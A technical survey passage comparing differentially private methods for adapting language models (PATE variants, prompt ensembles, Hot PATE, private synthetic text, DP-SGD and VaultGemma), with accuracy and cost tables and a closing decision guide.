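The PAC bound is less demanding than differential privacy because it averages over a random choice of training data that the system itself makes. It also assumes that the attacker knows the whole collection and is unsure only which half the real adapter was trained on. An addiction clinic could use the bound to hide whether a patient's record was in that half, but it would not limit what the text reveals about whether the person was a patient at all.

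The bound does not stop the system from repeating private text either. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested this with some of the artificial records. The adapters had not memorised the records well enough to vote for the secret tokens on their own, so the researchers forced every adapter whose data included a record to vote for its secret token. At b = 2⁻¹⁶, the system released that token about half the time, whether or not the record was in the real adapter's data, so an attacker could still read the secret while learning almost nothing about membership.

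This happens because each record was seen by half of the adapters. In PATE, a secret that occurs in one record can win only one vote out of hundreds, so noise will seldom make it the answer. Here it wins 64 of 128 votes, and after noise is added it is the answer about half the time. The test released only one token at a time. If each token of a longer secret had an independent 50% chance of being released correctly, a ten-token secret would come out in full about once in a thousand attempts, which is still a serious risk for a service that answers millions of queries.

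### The comparison with PMixED

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also ran their own implementation of PMixED on the same articles. They set both systems so that a membership attack could succeed at most 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 1 for PMixED. The next table gives next-token accuracy with random sampling, under the interpretation of PMixED's privacy budget that favours PMixED. The public model's accuracy was 24.4%.

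| Tokens to serve | PAC-private system | PMixED | PMixED tokens answered by the public model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.9% | 26.4% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 30.9% | 25.1% | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.9% | 24.5% | 85% |

PMixED behaves as its formula predicts. For a million tokens, the best setting queries the teachers so rarely that the public model generates most of the text.

The test does not show that the PAC-private system gives better accuracy for the same protection. The 73.1% limit holds for PMixED on any dataset, but for the PAC-private system it depends on the random choice of half the data. The small collection also limited PMixED to 32 teachers, compared with 80 in its original tests, and more teachers would have allowed each to depart further from the public model. The experiment did not include AdaPMixED, which would have been a closer match because it also accounts for how much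 the models agree.

### The cost of each token

Adapters solve most of the storage problem, but each one still has to make its own prediction. The table shows the number of models each system runs for one token, including the public model.

| System | Models run for each token |
|---|---|
| SubMix with 8 parts | 17 |
| PMixED with 80 teachers | 3.4 on average |
| AdaPMixED with 80 to 100 teachers | 81 to 101 |
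| PAC-private system | 129 |

Ginart and colleagues estimate SubMix's overhead at a factor of 8, but they seem to have counted the parts of the training data instead of the two models trained on each part. AdaPMixED has to run every teacher because nobody has yet found a valid way to combine its privacy accounting with random selection of teachers.

PMixED's low figure understates the computation needed for long texts. A teacher can predict the next token only after processing all the earlier ones with its own adapter. Each teacher has a 3% chance of being selected for a token, so it is selected about once every 33 tokens and must then process all the tokens it skipped. Over a long text, the 80 teachers therefore do nearly as much arithmetic as if all of them had run for every token, although processing the skipped tokens together is faster than processing them one at a time.

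Only Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani measured the time per token. On an Nvidia H100, a fast data-centre GPU, their 128 adapters took 29.7 milliseconds, compared with 5.9 for one ordinary model. Calculating and adding the noise took another 0.2 milliseconds. The slowdown is only fivefold because a single small model leaves most of the GPU idle, and the adapters can use the spare capacity. A busy service would normally fill that capacity with other users' requests, so running 128 adapters could cost much closer to 128 times as much as running one model.

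## Using prompts as teachers instead of trained models

In every ensemble described so far, the data holder had to train the teachers, even when each was only a small adapter. Prompts remove the need for training because a language model can often learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning. The data holder can therefore use one frozen model, put different private examples in each prompt, and treat each prompt as a teacher.

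Examples in a prompt can leak, as training data can. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) ran a membership attack on GPT-3 prompts that each contained one labelled record. The attacker submits a candidate record and checks the probability the model assigns to the record's correct label, which tends to be higher if the record is in the prompt. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 topics, the area under the attack's ROC curve was 0.84, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

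### PromptPATE

To prevent this, Duan and colleagues adapted PATE to prompts:

1. The data holder puts one labelled private example in each of 200 prompts.
2. The model labels up to 500 public inputs with each prompt. Confident-GNMax, the aggregator that refuses close votes, combines the 200 answers to each input.
3. Each labelled public input becomes a candidate for the student prompt. The data holder tests the candidates on the labelled public inputs and releases the best one.

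The released prompt contains one public sentence and its noisy label.

The table gives accuracy with Babbage, a small version of GPT-3, except in the last row, which uses the larger Curie. The tasks are classifying film reviews by sentiment (sst2), news articles by topic (AGNews), questions by type (TREC) and DBpedia entries by category. The reported ε is in brackets, at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Task | No example | Student prompt | Student prompt, public text from another source | Best private example, unprotected |
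|---|---|---|---|---|
| sst2 | 76.3% | 88.8% (0.178) | 87.2% (0.187) | 93.8% |
| AGNews | 62.0% | 71.7% (0.248) | 67.9% (0.258) | 78.2% |
| TREC | 40.7% | 52.8% (0.281) | 50.9% (0.293) | 58.7% |
| DBpedia | 44.2% | 80.3% (0.194) | 74.6% (0.203) | 85.6% |
| sst2, Curie | 82.0% | 92.3% (0.147) | 92.7% (0.154) | 95.2% |

The student prompt kept between 60% and 87% of the gain from the best private example. It lost only a few points when the public text came from elsewhere, such as news articles for the DBpedia task. Each test used 300 examples, so differences of two points could be chance. (The paper's abstract pairs the 92.7% with ε = 0.147, which belongs to the 92.3%.)

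Running the 200 prompts on 500 public inputs takes at most 100,000 calls to the model, a one-time expense. If a call takes 100 tokens, that is 10 million tokens, or about $10 at the price of roughly $1 per million that *Hot PATE* quotes for OpenAI's models. Testing every candidate prompt against every labelled input could add up to 250,000 calls, but these involve only public text. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 public inputs, so a fifth of the labelling calls would have given nearly the same accuracy. After that, each user's question takes one call, with no further privacy loss. The procedure uses only 200 private records, one in each prompt.

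Duan and colleagues also tested the first version of Anthropic's Claude, whose interface returned the next token but not its probability. With 400 teacher prompts and up to 200 public inputs, Claude classified 95.7% of the sst2 examples correctly using the student prompt, compared with 92.7% with no example in the prompt and 98.0% with the best private example. The reported ε was 0.048.

### Why the teachers agree, and what that does to ε

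Teachers that share a model start with the same knowledge and differ only in the example in their prompts. On an easy input, nearly all of them give the same label. Duan and colleagues suggest that this agreement is why their ε is so low. PATE's image teachers, by contrast, each had to learn digit recognition from 240 images.

The low privacy loss makes sense, because agreement that comes from the shared model reveals little about any private example. But teachers with the same weights make the same mistakes, which voting cannot correct. On AGNews, the vote without noise was 72.8% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the best single example.

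The reported ε values are harder to accept. They depend on the votes. The settings listed for sst2 are a threshold of 180 votes, σ₁ = 1 for the check and σ₂ = 20 for the answer. With so little noise in the check, a question whose leading label has 180 votes passes half the time, and one whose leading label has 179 votes passes 16% of the time. That difference is a privacy loss of about 1.1 from one question, six times the ε reported for the whole run. The loss is above 1 whenever the leading label has between 175 and 185 votes, which must happen at least occasionally among hundreds of inputs. Either the reported totals leave out the checks, or the listed settings are not the ones that produced them.

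The worst-case ε for 500 checks at σ₁ = 1 is nearly 370. Even without the checks, 100 answers at σ₂ = 20 have a worst-case ε of about 4.

Using more prompts would solve this with little computation. If the data holder uses 2,000 one-example prompts, drops the check, sets σ = 400 and stops after 100 answers, the worst-case ε is 0.19. Noise would change the result of an 1,800 to 200 vote only 0.23% of the time. This takes 2,000 private records and 200,000 calls, and the guarantee holds for any dataset.

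The contribution of the private examples is less clear. A person could label the one sentence in the student prompt by hand in a few seconds. Duan and colleagues did not test a prompt labelled by hand, or by the model without private examples, so some of the gain over using no example may not require private data. The gain on sst2 also shrank as the models improved, from 12.5 points with Babbage to 10.3 with Curie and 3.0 with Claude. PromptPATE is probably more useful when the labels follow an organisation's own rules, which no public model could have learned.

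PATE with prompts as teachers needs suitable public inputs, as ordinary PATE does. *TabPATE* (2026) removes this requirement for tables, using a model built for tabular data. Each column has a known type and range, so the data holder can generate random records within those ranges and have the teachers label them.

### Answering questions with private examples

In *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023) answer users' questions without a student prompt. For each question, their system draws a random sample of private examples, divides them among several prompts, and returns the result of a noisy vote.

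For classification, ten prompts with four examples each were enough. Ten teachers would be far too few for ordinary PATE, but here each of the 8,000 private examples has only a 0.5% chance of being used for a given question. That lowers the privacy loss enough to allow much less noise. The next table shows GPT-3 Babbage's accuracy under a privacy budget that covers 10,000 questions.

| Task | No examples | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | Ten prompts without noise |
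|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 93.8% | 93.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| AGNews | 52.6% | 75.5% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| TREC | 23.0% | 24.5% | 26.4% | 26.3% |

At ε = 3 the noise did almost no harm. On Amazon reviews and TREC it could do little harm, because the examples hardly helped even without privacy protection. Answering all 10,000 questions takes 100,000 calls, the same as PromptPATE's maximum for labelling, but PromptPATE's student can answer more questions afterwards.

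Voting on whole sentences would fail, since two prompts rarely produce exactly the same one. Wu and colleagues instead generate 100 complete answers, one per prompt, and combine them in one of two ways:

- Embeddings: the system turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and adds noise to the average. It then returns whichever of a set of answers written without private examples is closest to the result.
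- Keywords: the system counts the words in the 100 answers, privately selects the most common ones, and asks the model to write an answer that uses them.

The quality scores are ROUGE-1, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. For questions about scanned documents, the score was 19.1 with no examples. At ε = 1 it was 37.8 with embeddings and 59.9 with keywords. An ordinary, unprotected prompt with one private example scored 50.7. Keywords probably did better than this because words that appear in many of the answers are more likely to be right.

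Summarising conversations was harder. The model scored 35.3 with no examples, 40.0 with the best keyword method at ε = 1, and 43.3 with four unprotected examples. The privacy budget covered only 100 of the document questions. In a summarising test at ε = 3, the best keyword method lost little quality with up to 1,000 questions.

Later systems choose examples or combine answers differently. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) retrieves private examples that resemble the question. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* adds public examples and privately groups answers with similar meanings. *Private PoEtry* (2026) treats each prompt as an expert and multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of counting votes.

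### Hot PATE: when many answers are good

Combining finished answers works when they should all mean roughly the same thing, but not when a data holder wants varied text, such as a set of artificial customer letters. Voting on each token fails too, because several good next words split the vote, as in SeqPATE. *Hot PATE* solves this with coordinated sampling, in which the teachers choose tokens using shared random numbers, as in the PAC-private system.

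For each token j in the vocabulary, the system draws one random number u_j from an exponential distribution with mean 1. All the teachers use the same numbers. A teacher that gives token j a probability of p_j then votes for

argmax_j ( p_j / u_j ).

A token wins if its random number is small relative to its probability. Because the random numbers are exponentially distributed, each teacher still picks token j with probability exactly p_j. Only the relation between teachers' choices changes.

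Suppose three teachers give these probabilities for the word after "I would like to":

| Teacher | book | change | cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 10% | 20% |

The next table shows the votes for three sets of random numbers. In the first round, teacher A's ratios are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for "book", 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for "change" and 0.2/1.5 = 0.13 for "cancel", so it votes for "change".

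| Round | u for book, change, cancel | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.4, 1.5 | change | change | book |
| 2 | 0.3, 1.1, 0.8 | book | book | book |
| 3 | 2.0, 1.2, 0.1 | cancel | cancel | cancel |

The teachers mostly agree within a round, while the winning word varies from round to round. In general, two teachers with distributions p and p′ make the same choice with probability

Σ_j min(p_j, p′_j) / Σ_j max(p_j, p′_j).

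Teachers with identical distributions always agree. A and B agree with probability 0.9/1.1, or 82%, compared with 36% if they chose independently.

With 200 copies of teacher A, independent choices give about 100 votes for "book", 60 for "change" and 40 for "cancel" every time, so "book" nearly always wins unless noise changes the result. With coordinated choices, all 200 votes go to one word, which makes the gap between first and second place as wide as possible. The winning word still varies, with "book" chosen half the time, "change" 30% of the time and "cancel" 20%.

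Coordination adds no privacy loss, because the random numbers don't depend on the private data and, whatever their values, changing one record still changes at most one vote. The data holder can therefore use the same noisy aggregators and privacy accounting as before.

Coordinating the teachers' choices also separates shared knowledge from secrets better than averaging does. Suppose that in one case all 200 teachers give a word a 5% chance, and in another ten teachers give a name a 100% chance and the rest give it none. Both tokens have an average probability of 5%, and each gets about ten votes if the teachers choose independently. With coordinated choices, the name still gets ten votes, but the word gets all 200 about one time in 20 if the teachers' distributions are the same. A high vote threshold then lets the word through and blocks the name.

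The latest version of *Hot PATE* tests this on two tasks. In the first, 512 prompts each held ten instructions from Dolly, a public collection of requests for chatbots, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote a new instruction. With coordination, the leading token consistently got at least 60% of the votes. With independent votes, it often got less than 20% when many next words were reasonable. In one such case, no token ever got more than 17% of the independent votes, while repeated coordinated votes gave at least half to a variety of tokens.

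The second task used facts that the model could not have known. Each of 10,000 prompts listed numbers that someone on an imaginary planet ate for breakfast. A hundred of the numbers were the same in every prompt, and one was private to that prompt. The test measured the share of all votes that went to tokens with at least T votes. With coordination, this share was 20% at T = 2,000. With independent choices, it reached 20% only when T was lowered to 250, so coordination allows about eight times as much noise.

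These tests measured votes at single steps of generation, using the threshold as a stand-in for the privacy loss. They did not report ε or the quality of a finished set of texts, so they don't show how much text could be generated within a given privacy budget. The method also requires either each teacher's full list of probabilities or an interface that accepts shared random numbers. Without either, the data holder has to estimate the probabilities by running each prompt many times.

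### Synthetic text from prompted ensembles

A model can also use private prompts to generate synthetic text, which anyone can then use freely, like a student model. The difficulty is generating enough text before the privacy budget runs out. An early method by Xinyu Tang and colleagues added noise to the model's averaged probabilities for every token, and could generate fewer than ten texts at reasonable privacy levels.

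Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, increased the number of synthetic texts to thousands. They divide the private texts into fixed batches and use each batch to write its own synthetic texts. For every token, they run the model once for each private text in the batch, limit the resulting logits (the scores from which the model computes its probabilities) to between −c and c, average them, and sample a token.

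There is no separate noise. As in SubMix and PMixED, the random choice of a token provides the protection. With s texts in a batch and a sampling temperature of τ, where a higher temperature makes the choice more random, r tokens have a Rényi loss of at most ρα at every order α, with

ρ = (r/2) · (c / (sτ))².

This converts to ε = ρ + √(4ρ · ln(1/δ)). At s = 250, c = 10, τ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, 100 tokens give an ε of about 1.1 and 1,000 give about 3.5. Each private text belongs to only one batch, so every batch can use the full budget. The 120,000 articles in AGNews would make 480 batches and yield 48,000 tokens at ε = 1.1.

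The model also makes a public prediction from a prompt with no private text. If a noisy check shows that this prediction is close to the private ones, the system samples the token from it instead. The privacy loss therefore grows only with the number of tokens sampled from the private predictions. This helps most with structured text, where brackets and field names are easy to guess. For film records at ε = 1, the check raised the share of valid records from 74% to 93% and the number of records from 94 to 893.

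Amin and colleagues used batches of 127 to 2,047 texts, so generating each token took 128 to 2,048 runs of a model with 2 billion weights. They produced between 2,500 and 200,000 texts at ε from 1 to 10. To test the synthetic texts, they put 64 synthetic AGNews articles in a prompt for another model, which classified real articles. Its accuracy was 78.7% with synthetic articles generated at ε = 1, compared with 84.7% when the prompt contained 64 real articles. Larger generators, with up to 27 billion weights, hardly improved the results on DBpedia.

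The δ behind these figures was one divided by the number of training records, which is larger than usually recommended. The proof also assumes that each text's batch depends only on that text, but the code shuffled the texts into batches of equal size, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge.

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) reduced the number of runs. Most of a model's score for a token reflects ordinary grammar and general knowledge, which a prompt without private text already captures. The method therefore limits only the difference between the scores with and without private text in the prompt. This difference is usually small, so a limit of about 1 does little damage, whereas the earlier method needed 8 to 10. The permitted limit for a given ε grows with the number of private texts in a batch. For 500 tokens at ε = 10 and a temperature of 1, it is 0.5 with 7 texts, 1.1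 with 15 and 9.3 with 127.

The system also samples only from likely tokens. It takes the public model's top 100 and adds any others that one private text could have moved into the top 100, usually about ten. The public scores alone determine this list, so it adds no privacy loss.

The main test used hospital discharge notes and TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. The next table gives MAUVE scores, which measure how closely a set of generated texts resembles real text. The best possible score is 100.

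| Method | Model runs per token | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt only | 1 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| InvisibleInk, 7 notes per batch | 8 | 66.9 | 72.0 |
| InvisibleInk, 31 notes per batch | 32 | 69.2 | 75.0 |
| Amin and colleagues, 127 notes per batch | 128 | no text | 70.1 |

InvisibleInk did better than the earlier method while using a sixteenth as many runs. But the baseline in the first row uses no private notes, and at ε = 1 neither version of InvisibleInk clearly beat it. Even at ε = 10, InvisibleInk with 8 runs per token gained only about three points over that baseline. On Yelp reviews at ε = 10, a classifier trained on text InvisibleInk generated with 8 runs per token chose the right one of 50 categories 33.0% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the earlier method with 128 runs.

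According to Vinod and colleagues, a 2025 extension of the earlier method puts similar texts in the same batch and uses the median score instead of the average. Its privacy guarantee is tighter but depends on the data, while InvisibleInk's holds for any dataset and is known before the run.

*EPSVec* (2026) avoids a privacy loss for each token by not using private prompts to write the text. According to *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026), EPSVec measures how the model's internal activity differs between private texts and texts the model wrote itself. It adds noise to this difference once and uses the result to steer a frozen model, so the privacy loss is the same however many texts the model writes.

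### What stays unprotected

As with fine-tuned teachers, the guarantee does not cover the shared model's pre-training data. Pre-training also makes the accuracy results harder to interpret, because models have probably seen much of AGNews and other standard datasets. Vinod and colleagues chose the hospital notes partly because developers cannot legally train on them.

The private examples are also visible to whoever runs the model. In PromptPATE, the data holder sends each of the 200 private records to the host up to 500 times, without noise. The vote protects those records from people who later use the student prompt, but not from the host's staff or anyone who breaks into its logs. Duan and colleagues assume that the host is trustworthy and suggest a contract that restricts what it may do with the data. They leave methods for running a model on encrypted prompts to future work.

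*Locally Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2024) treats the host as untrusted and adds noise to the examples before they go into the prompt. Each example then needs enough noise to protect it on its own, whereas a vote can hide one record among hundreds. A data holder with suitable hardware can avoid relying on an untrusted host by running an open-weight model itself. Hot PATE's tests, Amin and colleagues' generator and InvisibleInk all used open-weight models. InvisibleInk also needs the full list of token scores, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

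## Choosing between PATE and noisy gradient training for a language model

A data holder who can train an open-weight model may not need an ensemble. DP-SGD, which adds noise during training, produces a single model that can answer any number of questions. For years the method was too slow and inaccurate for large language models, but better software and settings have made it fast and accurate enough for fine-tuning.

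### Why noisy gradients were expensive

Ordinary training adds up the gradients of a whole batch without computing each example's gradient separately. DP-SGD has to measure the length of each example's gradient before adding it to the rest. A gradient has one number per trainable weight, so with 7 billion trainable weights at 16 bits, each gradient takes 14 GB and the gradients for a batch of 1,000 take 14 TB. Handling the examples one at a time saves memory but leaves much of the GPU idle. Bao and Bindschaedler cite measurements in which one pass over the data took 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as without it.

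DP-SGD also needs large batches. The noise on each number in the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B, where C is the clipping limit and B is the batch size. A larger batch uses each record more often, which requires a larger σ. Up to a point, though, σ grows more slowly than B, so the noise on the average still falls. Li, Tramèr and colleagues got their best results from large batches and high learning rates in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021). Ordinary fine-tuning usually uses small values for both, so its default settings work badly with DP-SGD.

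Noisy gradient training adds separate noise for each trainable weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. Li and colleagues found that larger pre-trained models still did better at the same ε, although many researchers had expected the added noise to make them do worse.

Poor settings probably explain some of DP-SGD's bad reputation. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) trained all 125 million weights of RoBERTa-Base and averaged 68.5% accuracy on four language tasks. Li and colleagues reached 87.3% with the same model at a similar ε. They used larger batches and full-precision arithmetic, and turned classification into filling in a missing word, which is closer to the model's pre-training task. A PATE method that beats DP-SGD run with batches of 32, like the weaker baseline in the SeqPATE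 experiments, has therefore not been shown to beat well-tuned DP-SGD.

### Ghost clipping and private adapters

Clipping requires only the length of each gradient, and ghost clipping, which Li and colleagues introduced, finds that length without building the gradient. Suppose that a layer of the network receives a vector a_t for each token t of an example, and that g_t is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output at that token. The squared length of the example's gradient for that layer is

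Σ_s Σ_t (a_s · a_t) · (g_s · g_t),

where s and t both run over all the tokens. The computer needs only two tables with one entry for each pair of tokens. For GPT-2's vocabulary layer and a text of 256 tokens, they hold about 131,000 numbers, while the gradient itself has more than 38 million.

Once the computer has the length of every example's gradient, it multiplies each example's error by min(1, C/length) and runs the backward pass again, which gives the sum of the clipped gradients directly. The second backward pass increases the arithmetic by up to two thirds. In tests by Li and colleagues, ghost clipping used about a third as much memory as Opacus, a standard DP-SGD library, and almost as little as ordinary training. It could train GPT-2 Large on a 24 GB GPU, where Opacus could not fit even one example.

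The tables grow with the square of the text's length, so the saving disappears for long documents. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, instead estimate each gradient's length from about 32 random projections. If an estimate is too low, the gradient can exceed the limit even after clipping, but their privacy analysis allows for this and needs only slightly more noise. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, they report up to 40% less memory and half the computation for the largest layer, with about the same accuracy.

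Efficient gradient clipping is also harder when a model uses one table of weights for both input and output tokens. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that efficient clipping methods usually rely on adding up the squared gradient lengths from separate groups of weights, and that this doesn't work with a shared table. The paper still describes per-example gradients as the main bottleneck.

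Adapters further reduce the time and memory needed, because only the gradients for a small set of weights have to be clipped and given noise. Yu and colleagues measured one pass over a set of film reviews with RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights. Training the whole model privately took 715 seconds and 27.9 GB of memory, while training an adapter privately took 271 seconds and 6.1 GB.

At ε = 6.7, adapters reached an average accuracy of 90.3% on the four tasks with RoBERTa-Large, compared with 93.4% for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. The gap was wider with RoBERTa-Base, where adapters reached 87.2% and ordinary fine-tuning reached 91.8%. The privacy guarantees apply to each training example, not to all the examples from one person.

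Private fine-tuning also works for text generation. Li and colleagues trained a dialogue model on about 130,000 conversation entries at ε = 8. Human raters gave its replies an average of 3.09, compared with 3.26 for the same model trained without privacy and 3.74 for replies written by people.

### Pre-training: scaling laws and VaultGemma

Pre-training with noise is much harder because the model has to learn the language itself from noisy updates. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 4.5 million and 778 million weights at 18 noise levels. They used the results to predict how best to use a given budget of computation, data and privacy.

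For the same amount of computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best ordinary one and trains on far more text. With 10²² operations, the best size is about 100 million weights with privacy and about 10 billion without it. Ordinary training uses about 20 tokens per weight, while private training at ε between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000.

More computing also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improves beyond about 10²⁰ operations. To train a model with a billion weights optimally, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. They extrapolated this from smaller models, which predicted masked words instead of generating text. They left the scaling of private fine-tuning to future work.

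Google applied a revised version of these laws to VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights and was, at its release in 2025, the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That comes to 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the data and 53,000 tokens per weight.

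The table compares its accuracy with two models trained without privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The VaultGemma team conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Private training may not account for all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

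VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so a short text that appeared seven times has an ε of up to 14. When researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some.

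VaultGemma could give PATE's students a base model with its own privacy guarantee, which they otherwise lack. But the loss of ability is probably too large for most uses.

### What private training does to facts

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether private models make more false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, protecting each sequence of 512 tokens. They then gave the model article titles and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

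| Model | Articles on recent AI products and models | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

GPT-J's pretraining could not have covered most of the AI topics, and it seems to have learned almost nothing about them from private fine-tuning at ε = 8, though it retained its older knowledge. In the same study, VaultGemma was also less factually accurate than the ordinary Gemma models.

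In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, private models often had better perplexity than the non-private model while making more false claims. So the perplexity comparisons between SeqPATE and DP-SGD are weak evidence of factual accuracy. The tests did not include PATE, but I expect it to have similar trouble with rare facts, since a fact in one record reaches only one teacher. A system that needs such facts should look them up in a database with access controls.

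### Open models against closed ones

The most direct comparison of the two approaches for language models is *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations*. In it, Vincent Hanke and five co-authors compare four prompt-based methods for closed models with three forms of DP-SGD for open ones. The prompt-based methods are:

- PromptPATE;
- DP-ICL, the question-answering system by Wu and colleagues;
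- DP-FewShotGen, which writes artificial examples for a prompt one token at a time;
- DP-OPT, in which an open model on the data holder's own computer writes a private prompt for the closed model.

The DP-SGD methods train all the weights, an adapter, or a "soft prompt", which is a set of trainable numbers added to the model's input. The table gives the average accuracy on four classification tasks. The costs, in US dollars, include training and answering 10,000 questions.

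| Method | Model | ε | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private data | GPT-3 Davinci | 0 | 76.3% | $6.00 |
| PromptPATE | GPT-3 Babbage | under 0.3 | 69.6% | $11.44 |
| PromptPATE | Claude 2.1 | under 0.3 | 84.5% | $53.60 |
| DP-ICL | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 68.2% | $138.00 |
| DP-FewShotGen | GPT-3 Babbage | 8 | 64.2% | $1.96 |
| DP-OPT | GPT-3 Davinci | 8 | 81.4% | $8.10 |
| DP-SGD, soft prompt | RoBERTa-Large | 8 | 68.6% | $7.99 |
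| DP-SGD, all weights | RoBERTa-Large | 8 | 89.4% | $6.15 |
| DP-SGD, adapter | RoBERTa-Large | 8 | 89.3% | $3.85 |
| DP-SGD, adapter | Vicuna, 7 billion weights | 8 | 90.3% | $14.58 |

RoBERTa-Large is much smaller than the closed models, but with an adapter it scored higher on average than all of them and cost less than most. Results varied by task, however. PromptPATE with Claude beat the Vicuna adapter on both sentiment tasks (95.7% to 94.8% and 92.1% to 87.8%), but lost by 18 points on classifying questions by type and by 10 on recognising messages about disasters. DP-ICL's poor average comes mostly from its 16.2% on question types, which Hanke and colleagues attribute to an interface that returned too few token probabilities.

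PromptPATE's ε was far lower, but Hanke and colleagues found that a larger privacy budget hardly improved its results. When they tested the Vicuna adapter at ε = 0.1, it still beat PromptPATE with Babbage on three of the four tasks. However, Vicuna is the stronger model, and its accuracy on the disaster task was at most about 62%, well below the 76.4% that GPT-3 Davinci reached with no private data. At such a strict ε, the comparison may mostly reflect what the models could already do without private data.

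The fairest comparison of PATE and noisy gradient training uses the same model for both. Hanke and colleagues did this with OpenLLaMA, which has 13 billion weights, and extended PromptPATE to text generation so that it could summarise conversations. PromptPATE scored 34.2 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, and cost $19.43. An adapter trained with noisy gradients scored 40.1 and cost $27.51. DP-ICL with GPT-4 Turbo scored 33.4 and cost $3,419, because it ran the whole ensemble for every summary.

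The study also compares what the company hosting the model can see. PromptPATE and DP-ICL send it the private examples, as does DP-FewShotGen unless the data holder runs that step on an open model. DP-OPT sends only a differentially private prompt. With all four methods, the host also sees every question users ask. When the data holder trains and runs an open model on its own computers, no outside company sees the examples or the questions. This advantage comes from local hosting, so PromptPATE can have it too.

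The models and prices in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the dollar figures are out of date. The ensemble's extra calls are still a disadvantage, whatever each call costs.

### Where PATE still has an advantage

Data holders who can reach a model only through an interface cannot use DP-SGD because they cannot clip the model's gradients, but they can still count teachers' votes. Ponomareva and colleagues note that DP-SGD also cannot train discrete models or systems that are not trainable end to end. One example is a classifier that combines a language model with a keyword search and hand-written rules. PATE can treat the whole classifier as a teacher because it uses only the classifier's answers.

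PATE also suits separate owners who cannot pool their data, since they need to share only their teachers' votes with a trusted aggregator. DP-SGD can work across owners too, but the owners have to exchange information at every update.

Finally, PATE can give very strong privacy when a few answers are enough. The 2,000 one-example prompts described earlier can label 100 public inputs with a worst-case ε of 0.19. At that ε, DP-SGD would have to add very heavy noise while training on the same 2,000 records. PATE's advantage is largest when the model can nearly do the task already, so a data holder should first measure how well the model performs without private data.

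### Six questions in order

1. Are the weights available? If so, and the data holder can pool the records, a private adapter is the default. If not, try a smaller open model before building an ensemble around the closed one.
2. Is there public text of the right kind? PATE's student needs it and DP-SGD does not. If staff can label the public text themselves, they should. Five hundred notes at two minutes each take 17 hours and cause no privacy loss.
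3. How many records or people are there? Count whatever the guarantee protects. At ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, 200 updates that each use all N people put noise of about 32C/N on each number in the average gradient. That is 0.0004C for 80,000 people and 0.016C for 2,000. With only a few thousand, prompts as teachers may do better. PATE itself needs at least several hundred teachers.
4. Is the task classification or free text? PATE can compete on classification with few labels. For free text, the evidence favours DP-SGD.
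5. Must a model be released? If so, the choice is between a DP-SGD model and a PATE student, since an ensemble that answers users directly has to stay secret.
6. How many answers will the system serve? Voting on each question can work for a few thousand short answers. Beyond that, the data holder needs a model, a student prompt or private synthetic text.

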